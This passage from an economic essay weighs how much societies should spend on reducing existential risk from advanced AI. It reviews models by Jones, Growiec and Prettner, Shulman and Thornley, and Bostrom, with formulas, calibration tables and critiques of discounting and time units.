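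Countries would find it harder to share the burden of restraint than the burden of research. If a government makes its AI companies test longer or release later, its own country loses business and perhaps a military lead, while everyone on Earth gets the added safety. Shulman and Thornley warn that rival companies and nations may cut corners in a race to build advanced AI, and that those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to press ahead. If one country holds back and a less careful one takes the lead, the risk may barely fall. So even a government that valued foreign lives as much as its own citizens' would have reason to ask its rivals for commitments before it slowed down.

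## How much a self-interested society would spend on reducing AI risk

Shulman and Thornley tested whether a spending package of fixed size was worth its cost and found that it was. Their method doesn't show how much more a country should spend before the next dollar stops being worthwhile. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones tries to find that point for people who care only about their own lives. He assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever happens, and asks what share of its income a society should give up to make extinction less likely.

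His answer is at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, and often far more. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley proposed spending about $1 billion a year on reducing AI risk.

### One person, one period, one risk

In the model, a single person stands for the whole society. She has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period of some years, humanity either goes extinct or survives. The chance of extinction, p(x), is lower the more she spends. If she survives, she enjoys the rest of her life, which is worth V. She multiplies V by a discount factor, β, because it comes later. She therefore chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

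u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

(Jones uses the letters δ and η for other quantities. Here they keep their meanings from the Ramsey formula.)

She should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much welfare as it protects:

u′(c) = −p′(x) × β × V

The left side is the welfare she loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the cut in risk which that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c) × c turns the condition into a formula for s, the share of income that goes on safety:

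s / (1 − s) = e × p × v

Here e is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The risk is p, and v is the discounted value of her remaining life, as a multiple of her current consumption.

Jones first puts rough numbers into the formula. He thinks it plausible that 1% more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its size, for example from 1% to 0.9999%. He considers 1% over the next two decades a reasonable benchmark for the risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The formula then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which he reads as a case for spending at least 1.8% of GDP.

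### The calibration and its results

For the full calculation, Jones needs a curve that relates spending to risk. He assumes that the risk is 1% if society spends nothing, that unlimited spending would cut it to 0.5%, and that spending a whole year's GDP would cut it to 0.75%. He also assumes that the danger arrives once, after ten years. An average 40-year-old American has about 40 years left and will have lived ten of them by then, so he lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. He discounts future welfare by 1% a year (a δ of about 1%), sets η to 2, and gives future generations no weight.

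On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows how that figure changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
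| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective safety research can lower optimal spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, society should spend 12.5% of GDP, below the baseline, because less money achieves the same reduction in risk. In the last row, Jones adds a future generation as large as the present one and gives each newborn twice the value of a 40-year-old, since newborns have about twice as many years ahead. This triples the value at stake but less than doubles optimal spending, because each further dollar removes less risk than the one before.

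Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain number at random from a range. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Only about 2% of runs fell in between, so in this model a society should nearly always spend either a great deal or nothing. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't measure the probability that heavy spending is right.

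Which societies should spend nothing? Jones derives a simple test. Spending is worthwhile only if this product is greater than 1:

(share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes) × (years of spending) × (willingness to pay)

Willingness to pay is the value, in years of GDP, of removing all the risk that can be removed. After discounting, $7.5 million is about 120 years of consumption, so removing half of a 1% risk of losing it is worth 0.6 of a year. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were a tenth as large, or spending a fifth as effective, the product would fall below 1 and the society should spend nothing on reducing the risk.

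Jones discounts at only 1% a year, so a critic of Stern might suspect that Jones's result depends on the low rate. Jones doesn't test the 7% rate used by American regulators, but it is easy to put into his formula. Discounting over ten years at 7% reduces the value of the remaining life to 51% of its undiscounted level, compared with 90% at Jones's rate. Willingness to pay falls to 0.34 and the product to about 1.7, which is still above 1. Solving his full equation at 7% gives optimal spending of about 9.6% of GDP. This is a harsh test, because his 1% is a rate of pure time preference, while the 7% is a rate for discounting money.

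### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The cost to each person, relative to the benefit, is a more serious problem than the discount rate. In the baseline, someone who consumes $56,000 a year gives up 15.8% of it for ten years, or about $88,000 in total, to reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If her life is worth $10 million, that reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 to her, so she would be paying almost three times its value.

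The mismatch seems to come from inconsistent time units. Jones's period lasts ten years, and he counts all ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls. But he sets the value of life at 180 times one year's consumption, when the equivalent is 18 times consumption over ten years. This makes safety spending look ten times as cost-effective as his assumptions imply. He avoids the problem in his introduction, where he values avoiding a 1% risk at $100,000, a little more than a year's GDP per person. Spreading that sum over 10 to 20 years gives 5% to 10% of income a year, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces risk.

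Counting ten years of costs lowers the product in the spending test from 3 to 0.3, and the optimum in Jones's baseline is then to spend nothing. Spending 15.8% of GDP is still optimal if the danger is 10% rather than 1%, and spending 8.3% is still optimal if it is 5%. Jones quotes 10% and 5% as median answers from a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, though the researchers weren't estimating the danger over the next ten years alone. In the simulations, where the risk never exceeds 2%, the share of runs with zero spending would rise well above a third.

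In his published chapter in the University of Chicago Press volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. He still gave the average of about 8% when Gilson interviewed him in January 2026.

The correction doesn't undermine the smaller programme that Shulman and Thornley argued for, because a curve like Jones's is a poor guide to a field as neglected as AI safety. On his curve, removing half of the removable risk takes a full year's GDP, about $31 trillion, and the first dollars reduce risk hardly more than later ones. Spending $10 billion would lower a 1% risk by only about 0.0001 percentage points, far less than the 0.00155 points the programme needs to break even on cautious inputs.

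Jones's quick estimate assumes, more optimistically, that each 1% increase in spending cuts the risk by the same proportion, however small the budget, so the first billions reduce the risk a lot. With the value of life corrected to 18, it gives 0.01 × 1% × 18 = 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year. The budget is therefore $56 billion or nothing depending on which assumption about the research is used, and neither assumption is based on measurement. By comparison, raising the discount rate from 1% to 7% cuts the benefit by less than half.

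### What the pandemic can show

Jones also draws on the experience of Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate he puts at about 0.3%. People cut back so much on work, travel and shopping that the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP. Jones argues that if a country gives up that much to avoid a 0.3% risk, it should be willing to give up a comparable amount to reduce the risk from AI, which many experts consider at least as large.

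Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had reached a similar conclusion in 2020, estimating that Americans would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. The actual loss was modest by comparison.

The comparison with the pandemic shows that a rich country can quickly accept a large economic loss to save lives, but it is much weaker evidence about the right amount to spend. Jones grants that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was optimal. The short duration matters more than he allows. Four percent of one year's GDP, spread over the ten years of his AI scenario, is 0.4% a year, or about $125 billion. That is a huge sum for safety research, but well below the average of his simulations.

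The 0.3% is also the wrong number to compare with the cost, because it counts the people who died despite the precautions. The lost output should be compared with the number of deaths the precautions prevented, which is uncertain. Much of the loss came from people staying home to protect themselves and their families, which gave them some immediate safety. Individuals can't lower their own risk from AI in that way, so a government would have to collect the money and persuade taxpayers that a danger they have never seen is real.

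Covid-19 mostly killed old people, while extinction would also kill children. The average victim of extinction would therefore lose many more years of life, which strengthens Jones's case.

The pandemic is also a poor guide to the AI companies' situation. Jones described it to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that slowing down alone won't prevent a disaster and that it may be more careful than its rivals. His model leaves this out because one person makes every decision. He suggests taxing the specialised chips that run AI to fund safety research, and cites the international control of nuclear weapons as a precedent.

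### Whether to build it at all

Jones asks only how to spend money once advanced AI is on its way. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business also ask whether a society should build it. They consider transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Their imaginary planner weighs humanity's whole future, so their argument isn't purely selfish, but with a δ of 3% the next fifty years carry 78% of the weight.

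They set out the possible futures as a tree with four branching points:

- transformative AI arrives, with probability p₁;
- it takes over the most important decisions, with probability p₂;
- its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start, with probability p₃;
- if its goals are good at first, it fails to correct them when circumstances change, with probability p₄.

Disaster can happen by either of the last two routes, so its overall probability is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If every component probability is 50%, the total is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner show how other values reproduce the public estimates of well-known people, from more than 95% for the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, but they stress that the component values are their own illustrations. They calculate how much risk the planner would accept in exchange for faster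 growth, rather than forecasting the risk itself.

If AI never takes over, consumption grows at 1.75% a year. If it does, and all goes well, growth could reach 30%. The planner's δ ranges from 0.2% to 5%, with 3% as the baseline, and the baseline η is 1.5. On those baseline values, the planner builds transformative AI only in narrow circumstances:

- if extinction might follow at once, the chance of it must be below 0.28%;
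- if extinction is certain but delayed, it must be at least 196 years away;
- if the chance of immediate extinction is 0.003% and disaster could also come after fifty years, the chance of that later disaster must be below 1.2%;
- if the danger keeps mounting as people grow richer, the planner never builds it.

The first three limits are equivalent. At a δ of 3%, everything that happens after year 196 carries only 0.28% of the total weight, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. A catastrophe fifty years away would destroy about 22% of the weight, so a 1.2% chance of one is also equivalent to a roughly 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

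The planner turns down so much growth to avoid so small a risk because welfare has an upper limit when η is above 1. People already near that limit would gain little from becoming a thousand times richer, but would lose almost everything in an extinction. When η is exactly 1, welfare has no upper limit, and the planner accepts much larger risks in exchange for growth.

| η | Highest chance of immediate extinction the planner accepts (δ of 3%, growth of 30%) |
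|---|---|
| 1 | about 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

The range of η in this table is narrower than the one climate economists disagreed over, yet across it the acceptable risk varies from nearly 50% to one in 100,000. The discount rate has a smaller and less predictable effect. At an η of 1, a planner with a δ of 0.2% accepts a risk of about 88%, while one with a δ of 5% accepts only about 34%. The more patient planner accepts more risk because she gives more weight to the wealth that growth would eventually bring.

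The 0.28% also depends on a less visible assumption about the level of consumption at which life is worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would mean that anyone with more than a dollar or so a year has a life worth living. That places today's people at 99.5% of the ceiling, with almost nothing left to gain. If today's consumption were only 100 times the worthless level, the same formula would put the limit at about 6%. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion and that no one knows how individual attitudes to risk translate into humanity's attitude to extinction. A regulator therefore could not use 0.28% as a threshold, though a planner with a high η would be cautious on any of these figures.

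Growiec and Prettner assume that nobody can stop the technology and calculate how much consumption a planner would give up to eliminate the danger. With η = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because, in an economy growing at 30% a year, the remaining 12.5% would exceed today's total consumption within seven years. Even if p₃ and p₄ are only 1% each, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year.

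They conclude that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But these sums are the most the planner would pay for a guarantee, which nobody can provide. Jones does include a term for how effective safety spending is, and his results depend heavily on it. Growiec and Prettner's figures set an upper limit on sensible spending but don't show that any particular programme is worth its cost.

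In their companion paper, *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) offer a reason why societies spend so little. They argue that extinction risk makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less incentive to invest in avoiding it. Stern's allowance for extinction in δ was a mild version of this effect. If humanity faces a 2% chance of extinction every year, welfare fifty years from now keeps only 36% of its weight, which reduces the value of a safety measure's benefits at that point by the same proportion.

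In Jones's model, by contrast, doubling the baseline risk raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP. The two results differ because the danger in Jones's model strikes only once and spending can remove part of it. Any danger that spending can't remove, or that returns every year, makes the future less worth protecting. So people who think an AI catastrophe is very likely whatever anyone does have a weaker selfish reason to pay for safety research than people who think the danger is moderate and preventable.

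## The reply that concern for future generations is still needed

Most longtermists accept that AI safety research is worth its cost to people now alive, but many think concern for future generations is still needed. A programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a worse use of money than something else. The interests of living people also give little reason to fear extinction more than a disaster that a few survive. Toby Ord, who supplied the risk estimates that Shulman and Thornley use, thinks that human extinction would be especially bad for reasons beyond the number of deaths.

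### Worth its cost, or the best use of the money?

Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves in expectation, which passes the American cost-benefit test. Someone who cares equally about all living people would count everyone it protects, which brings the cost down to $80,000 a life. But GiveWell, which ranks charities by results, estimated that handing out malaria bednets saves a life for about $4,500.

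Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money, have made the same comparison for several causes. The table lists their rough figures beside those for the package and excludes people not yet born.

| Spending | Cost per life saved | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's package | $80,000 | $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 pp |
| The same package | $16,000 | $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.5 pp |
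| Biosecurity | $104,000 | $250 billion removes a hundredth of a 3% extinction risk |
| Bednets | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate |
| Farm-animal welfare | $450 for the equivalent of a human life | ten times as effective as bednets |
| AI safety | $375 | $3 billion removes a hundredth of a 10% extinction risk |

The AI figure starts from a guess by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that an extra $100 million a year could cut the risk by 1% of its size. Over thirty years that comes to $3 billion and, on Ord's 10% estimate of the risk, would save 8 million lives in expectation. The biosecurity figure comes from researchers who called it conservative. Both figures are too favourable in one respect, because Ord's risks cover a century and nearly everyone now alive will have died of something else by its end. If the danger stays constant over the century, counting only people alive today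 roughly doubles the cost per life saved.

The farm-animal figure is weaker still, because it converts animal suffering into human lives by comparing numbers of neurons. Anyone who gives a chicken more weight than that will find the farm-animal work cheaper. They will also have to accept that preventing human extinction is less valuable if only the near future counts, because extinction would end factory farming.

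By these figures, AI safety is well ahead of bednets and biosecurity is well behind them, but a modest change in the guesses could reverse either result. The blogger Scott Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for about $30 million. He thought $30 million spent on AI would probably do much better. He may be right, but his threshold is equivalent to $3 billion for cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points, only three times the most that some grantmakers have proposed paying.

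To pass the American test on cautious inputs, Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion AI programme has to remove about 0.15% of the AI risk Ord estimates for the decade. It has to remove about 4% to save lives as cheaply as bednets.

This matters to donors and people choosing careers who count all living people equally, but less to a finance ministry. A government that counts only its own citizens gets no benefit from bednets in Africa, so bednets do not compete with AI safety in its calculations.

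Ord found a similar problem within the government's own method when he commented on a draft that Shulman and Thornley posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023. He pointed out that a cost-benefit test applies to each further dollar, so a package that passes narrowly on average probably contains parts that fail. His objection is strongest against the expensive biological measures. On the cautious inputs, the Nucleic Acid Observatory must cut the risk by 0.019 percentage points to pay for itself, about twelve times the reduction the AI programme needs.

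He also thought the package would do about 25 times worse in Britain, which has a fifth of America's population and, by his reckoning, a fifth of its official value of life. Thornley replied that the main calculation was deliberately cautious. But even the less cautious return of $20 for each dollar, divided by 25, is only 80p for each pound in Britain, so Britain would need other countries to share the cost. Thornley takes some hope from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, it succeeded because cost-benefit analysis favoured American action even if no other country joined.

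### Nearly everyone, or everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, and he expected most people to think the opposite.

If only living people count, the majority view is correct. In a world of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. A longtermist also counts the people who would never be born. Nick Bostrom estimates, conservatively in his view, that humanity's future could hold at least 10^16 lives of normal length, which is more than a million for each person alive today.

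The two views therefore rank dangers differently. Ord estimates that a full-scale nuclear war is half as likely this century as an AI catastrophe, which makes it about half as serious a danger if measured by deaths. But he puts the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Shulman and Thornley accept that a longtermist government would probably move money from nuclear measures to AI and pandemics, but add that a nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to other existential catastrophes.

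The difference is largest for refuges, well-stocked shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge that kept 50,000 people alive while everyone else died would reduce the death toll by about 0.0006%. That is a very small benefit if only the lives of people alive today count, but for a longtermist, those survivors could preserve almost everything of value.

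The distinction often matters less for AI than for pandemics or nuclear war, because an AI system capable of killing billions might also be able to kill the survivors. But it would matter a great deal if machines took permanent control and left people alive. A test that counts only deaths would show no loss, while a longtermist might consider nearly everything lost.

### Ord's moral objection

Ord thinks longtermism is broader than the argument about vast numbers of future people. Someone might see humanity as a partnership between generations, as Edmund Burke saw society, and feel a duty not to let their own generation break a chain 10,000 generations long. Ord would call that person a longtermist too. The economists Growiec and Prettner share part of this intuition. They point out that the human species survives because its members die at different times, and that extinction would also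 destroy humanity's history and heritage. Adding up the value of individual lives leaves out this further loss.

This kind of view need not demand unlimited sacrifice. Most people who believe that everyone matters equally, wherever they were born, do not conclude that rich countries must give away nearly everything they have. Ord says that believing people matter equally whenever they are born does not require such sacrifice either. In *The Precipice*, he wrote that the world spent less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on existential risks, and he proposed raising that at least a hundredfold and perhaps eventually to 1%. Jones's model gives the same 1% share, in most cases, for people who care only about themselves.

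Thornley agreed that such arguments do not ask too much, but objected that they do not tell a government how much a measure must reduce the risk per billion dollars to deserve funding. The criticism is fair, since Ord's 1% reflects a sense of proportion rather than a calculation, whereas cost-benefit analysis does provide a threshold.

Ord also doubted that their approach would persuade many people. He thought that cost-benefit arguments influence civil servants making routine choices but have little effect on voters or elected politicians, and that some people find the method repellent. Thornley replied that the test should be used to choose which policies to support, and that campaigners could still use other arguments to win support for them. The two ended up close to agreement on this point.

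Ord's claim is plausible, though he offered no evidence about voters. Even so, the claim doesn't show that politicians need longtermism, since they could make Alexander's simpler point that AI might kill the voters themselves.

### Would the two policies fund the same things?

Shulman and Thornley reply that the practical difference is small. The best measures against extinction, such as AI safety research and better biosecurity, also save the lives of people alive today at low cost. A government guided by cost-benefit analysis would therefore fund them, as would one that saw the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. Their chart of this overlap is only illustrative, and they say the positions are provisional and not to scale.

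They also argue that further spending would achieve less and less, partly because each safeguard reduces the risk left for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and a network that detects new pathogens might halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the combined risk by 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, adding the other would cut it by only 0.25.

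Jones's model gives some support to this reasoning, despite its problem with time units. Counting one future generation nearly doubles optimal spending but lowers the remaining risk by only about a sixth.

Still, the argument assumes that cheap measures are the effective ones. Shulman and Thornley's examples of measures too costly to pass a cost-benefit test include paying researchers large salaries to stop working on dangerous technologies. If safety research achieves little and only a long delay would help, such payments might offer most of the available protection, and the two governments would then differ a great deal.

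A small difference in risk can also be a large difference in value. Cutting extinction risk by a further 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 living people in expectation, or a trillion lives on Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives. Because returns fall, the two policies would leave humanity facing similar risks, but a longtermist who accepts Bostrom's figure would still care a great deal about the remaining difference.

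### Five dollars a head

Shulman and Thornley concede that the benefits to living people do not justify the cost of refuges. They propose counting altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. They follow the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that cost-benefit analysis should include such sums. There are American precedents, such as when the Department of Justice justified a rule on disabled access partly by what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay for it. The department noted that a few pennies each would be enough.

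If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. That is more than the $1 billion a year Shulman and Thornley propose for AI. They say the $1.65 billion would build extensive refuges, though they give no cost estimate. People would give this money entirely out of concern for future generations, so here Shulman and Thornley accept the longtermists' claim and offer a democratic way to fund the projects.

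Their optimism that people would pay draws on *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which tested a version of Parfit's question. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. The table gives the share who chose the latter, meaning they thought extinction uniquely bad.

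| What participants read | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A description of a very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. Another test partly supports this. When the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, the British share rose to 47%, but the American rise was not statistically significant. The reminder that extinction would leave humanity with no future was also a strong hint. It may have brought out participants' considered views, or just shown them which answer the researchers had in mind. Participants also didn't have to pay anything to back up their answers.

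Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report newer, less encouraging evidence in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, though they did find that Americans care about extinction. The median participant thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk and believed it already spent 2%, thousands of times Ord's estimate of actual spending. Participants' strongest reasons for thinking extinction bad included the loss of human progress and a duty to protect future generations. This supports Ord's claim that many ordinary moral views give extinction special importance.

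Support weakened when other causes competed for money. When the researchers asked only about extinction risk, about 63% agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. Another group ranked eight issues, and reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities by giving some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. The training included examples in which an unlikely disaster deserved attention because so many people could die. It did not change participants' priorities. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group.

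These results weaken the hope that explaining the argument will steadily increase what people are willing to pay, but they don't refute Shulman and Thornley's proposal. The training included no argument for the value of future generations, and the researchers did not ask about a $5 contribution, which someone who ranks extinction sixth could still make every year.

### What voters would refuse

Finally, Shulman and Thornley answer that a government which gave overwhelming weight to future generations would lose voters' support. It might raise taxes, cut Social Security and medical care, and build underground colonies whose residents never leave, for tiny reductions in risk. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democracy could not adopt and maintain it.

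Ord objected that the phrase "democratically unacceptable" blurs what is infeasible with what is wrong. He argued that elected leaders may act on their voters' ideals as well as their interests, and that people admire some leaders for moving ahead of public opinion, as with the ending of slavery. He also thought the target was a straw man, since he knew of no serious advocate who ignores political limits. Ord gave the example of a $10 million safety policy that saves a tenth of a life, or $100 million per life. Thornley agreed that this policy was not democratically unacceptable, because a policy has to exceed what citizens would pay by both a large factor and a large sum to count as such.

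That concession leaves room for much more spending. The package costs about $40 billion a year, while 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion, and Shulman and Thornley have not shown that voters would reject every amount in between. Their stronger argument is that if the public suspects longtermists would sacrifice living people whenever they had the power, it may refuse even the spending that benefits everyone. They therefore want longtermists to commit, in private as well as in public, to policies that pass a cost-benefit test that includes altruistic willingness to pay.

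### A floor for public spending

A rough calculation shows how far apart the views are. Suppose, following 80,000 Hours, that when the world spends $100 million a year on AI safety, cutting the risk by one percentage point costs $30 billion. Suppose also that each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk, so that this cost rises in proportion to the budget. The table gives the yearly budget at which each decision-maker should stop adding money.

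| Decision-maker | Whose lives count | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Donor who could buy bednets instead | everyone now alive | $1.2 billion |
| US government, on Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs | Americans | about $21 billion |
| Longtermist who could buy bednets instead | 10^16 future people | more than the world's income |

The assumed curve is only a guess, so the individual amounts mean little, but their order is more informative. The donor cares about far more people than the American government does, yet stops spending much earlier because she has a cheaper way to save lives. The longtermist never stops, which is the excess that Shulman and Thornley warn about.

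The present-generation case can therefore justify a minimum level of public spending on AI safety. A government that cares only about its own citizens should fund every measure that passes its usual test for public spending, and concern for future generations is a reason to spend more. But the case cannot show that a donor should give their next dollar to AI safety rather than to bednets or work on farm animals. That depends on how much others have already spent, how well the research works, and whether the donor gives moral weight to farm animals or people not yet born.

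## The case for building advanced AI sooner, from the interests of people alive today

The calculations so far weigh the deaths that advanced AI might cause against the cost of preventing them or, in Growiec and Prettner's model, against faster growth. They leave out the deaths that AI might prevent, which are the main issue in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Longtermists use Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, but in this paper he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and applies it to people alive now.

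About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence (roughly, an AI far more capable than any person) could cure diseases, reverse ageing and help governments avoid wars and engineered plagues. Without one, nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century. He therefore compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because the player's life was not in danger before the game.

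### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he estimates that the average person has 40 more years to live, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Someone who faced that risk at every age would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

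If the launch kills everyone at once with probability p, life expectancy after choosing it is (1 − p) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years whenever

p < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

People who care only about their expected years of life should prefer a launch at any risk of death up to about 97% if superintelligence leads to medicine that greatly extends their lives. If that medicine only raises their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

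Growiec and Prettner's planner, by contrast, refused any immediate risk above 0.28% on their baseline values. Their planner could gain only wealth, and extra wealth quickly becomes less valuable as people get richer. In Bostrom's first calculation, people gain years of life, and the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first.

### How time preference moves the threshold

That equal weighting also means a year of life in 2900 counts as much as next year. Bostrom relaxes this assumption by adding pure time preference, which is δ in the Ramsey formula and ρ in his notation.

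The effect is easiest to see by working out what a life is worth with discounting. Suppose a person has the same risk of dying, m, every year, and each year she is alive has quality q. Her chance of still being alive shrinks at a rate of m a year, and the weight she gives to later years shrinks at δ. Adding up all her future years gives q / (δ + m). Let m₀ and q₀ stand for life without superintelligence, and m₁ and q₁ for life after a successful launch. Launching now is better than never launching if

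(1 − p) × q₁ / (δ + m₁) > q₀ / (δ + m₀)

and the highest risk worth taking is therefore

p* = 1 − q₀(δ + m₁) / (q₁(δ + m₀))

Bostrom gives this threshold without δ, but the version with δ follows from the equations in his appendix, assuming safety research makes no progress. He sets m₀ to 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ to 1/1,400. The table applies the formula to several values of δ.

| Pure time preference (δ) | Remaining life without superintelligence, in discounted years | Remaining life after a successful launch, in discounted years | Highest risk worth taking, same quality of life | Highest risk worth taking, life twice as good |
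|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 38 | 583 | 93% | 97% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 61% | 80% |
| 3% (Nordhaus, at first) | 18 | 33 | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% | 66% |
| 7% | 11 | 14 | 26% | 63% |

These thresholds are calculated from the formula, but they agree with Bostrom's results. He gives eight sets of results for a world in which safety research makes no progress, with δ between 0% and 5% and life afterwards equally good, twice as good or ten times as good. In every set, the best choice switches from "launch as soon as possible" to "never" at the calculated threshold. The 7% row uses the American regulators' higher rate, which his tables don't cover, and is again a harsh test.

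In Bostrom's tables, the best choice for someone who faces a 50% risk from launching advanced AI is to launch at once if the discount rate, δ, is 0%, and never to launch if it is 3%. If the risk and the 3% rate stay the same but life after a launch would be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

The climate economists who wanted stronger protection argued for a low δ. Here a low δ supports taking a larger risk, because the benefit is spread over centuries. The same was true for Growiec and Prettner's planner at an η of 1. Stern's δ of 0.1% would justify a 93% risk, and Nordhaus's 3% would justify less than half that. Stern wouldn't have reached this conclusion, because he also counted people not yet born.

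A higher discount rate δ can't remove the benefit entirely if life gets better as well as longer. Extra centuries lose nearly all their value at a high δ, but daily life starts improving soon after the launch. If life becomes twice as good, the threshold stays at or above 50% for any δ.

The assumption of a constant risk of death also affects the threshold. It gives the right average of 40 years, but has many people dying early and some living far longer, and discounting gives the late survivors little weight. If everyone instead had exactly 40 years left, the threshold at a δ of 3% would be about 28%, not 44%. The realistic figure is somewhere between the two, because people's remaining years vary a great deal with age.

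### Waiting for safer AI

Launching now or never is an artificial choice, since people could also wait while research makes AI safer. Bostrom assumes that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting has a cost, because 2.5% of the people who might have benefited die every year. It stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + δ + r)

where r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year and δ is zero, the best time to launch is when 18.6% remains. At that point, another year of research would remove about 2 percentage points of risk, and the extra deaths would cost about as much.

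The next table shows the best delay in Bostrom's results when the risk at the start is 50%.

| Assumptions | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ of 0% | launch at once | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| δ of 1.5% | launch at once | 3.0 years | 10.4 years | 3.9 years |
| δ of 3% | never | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
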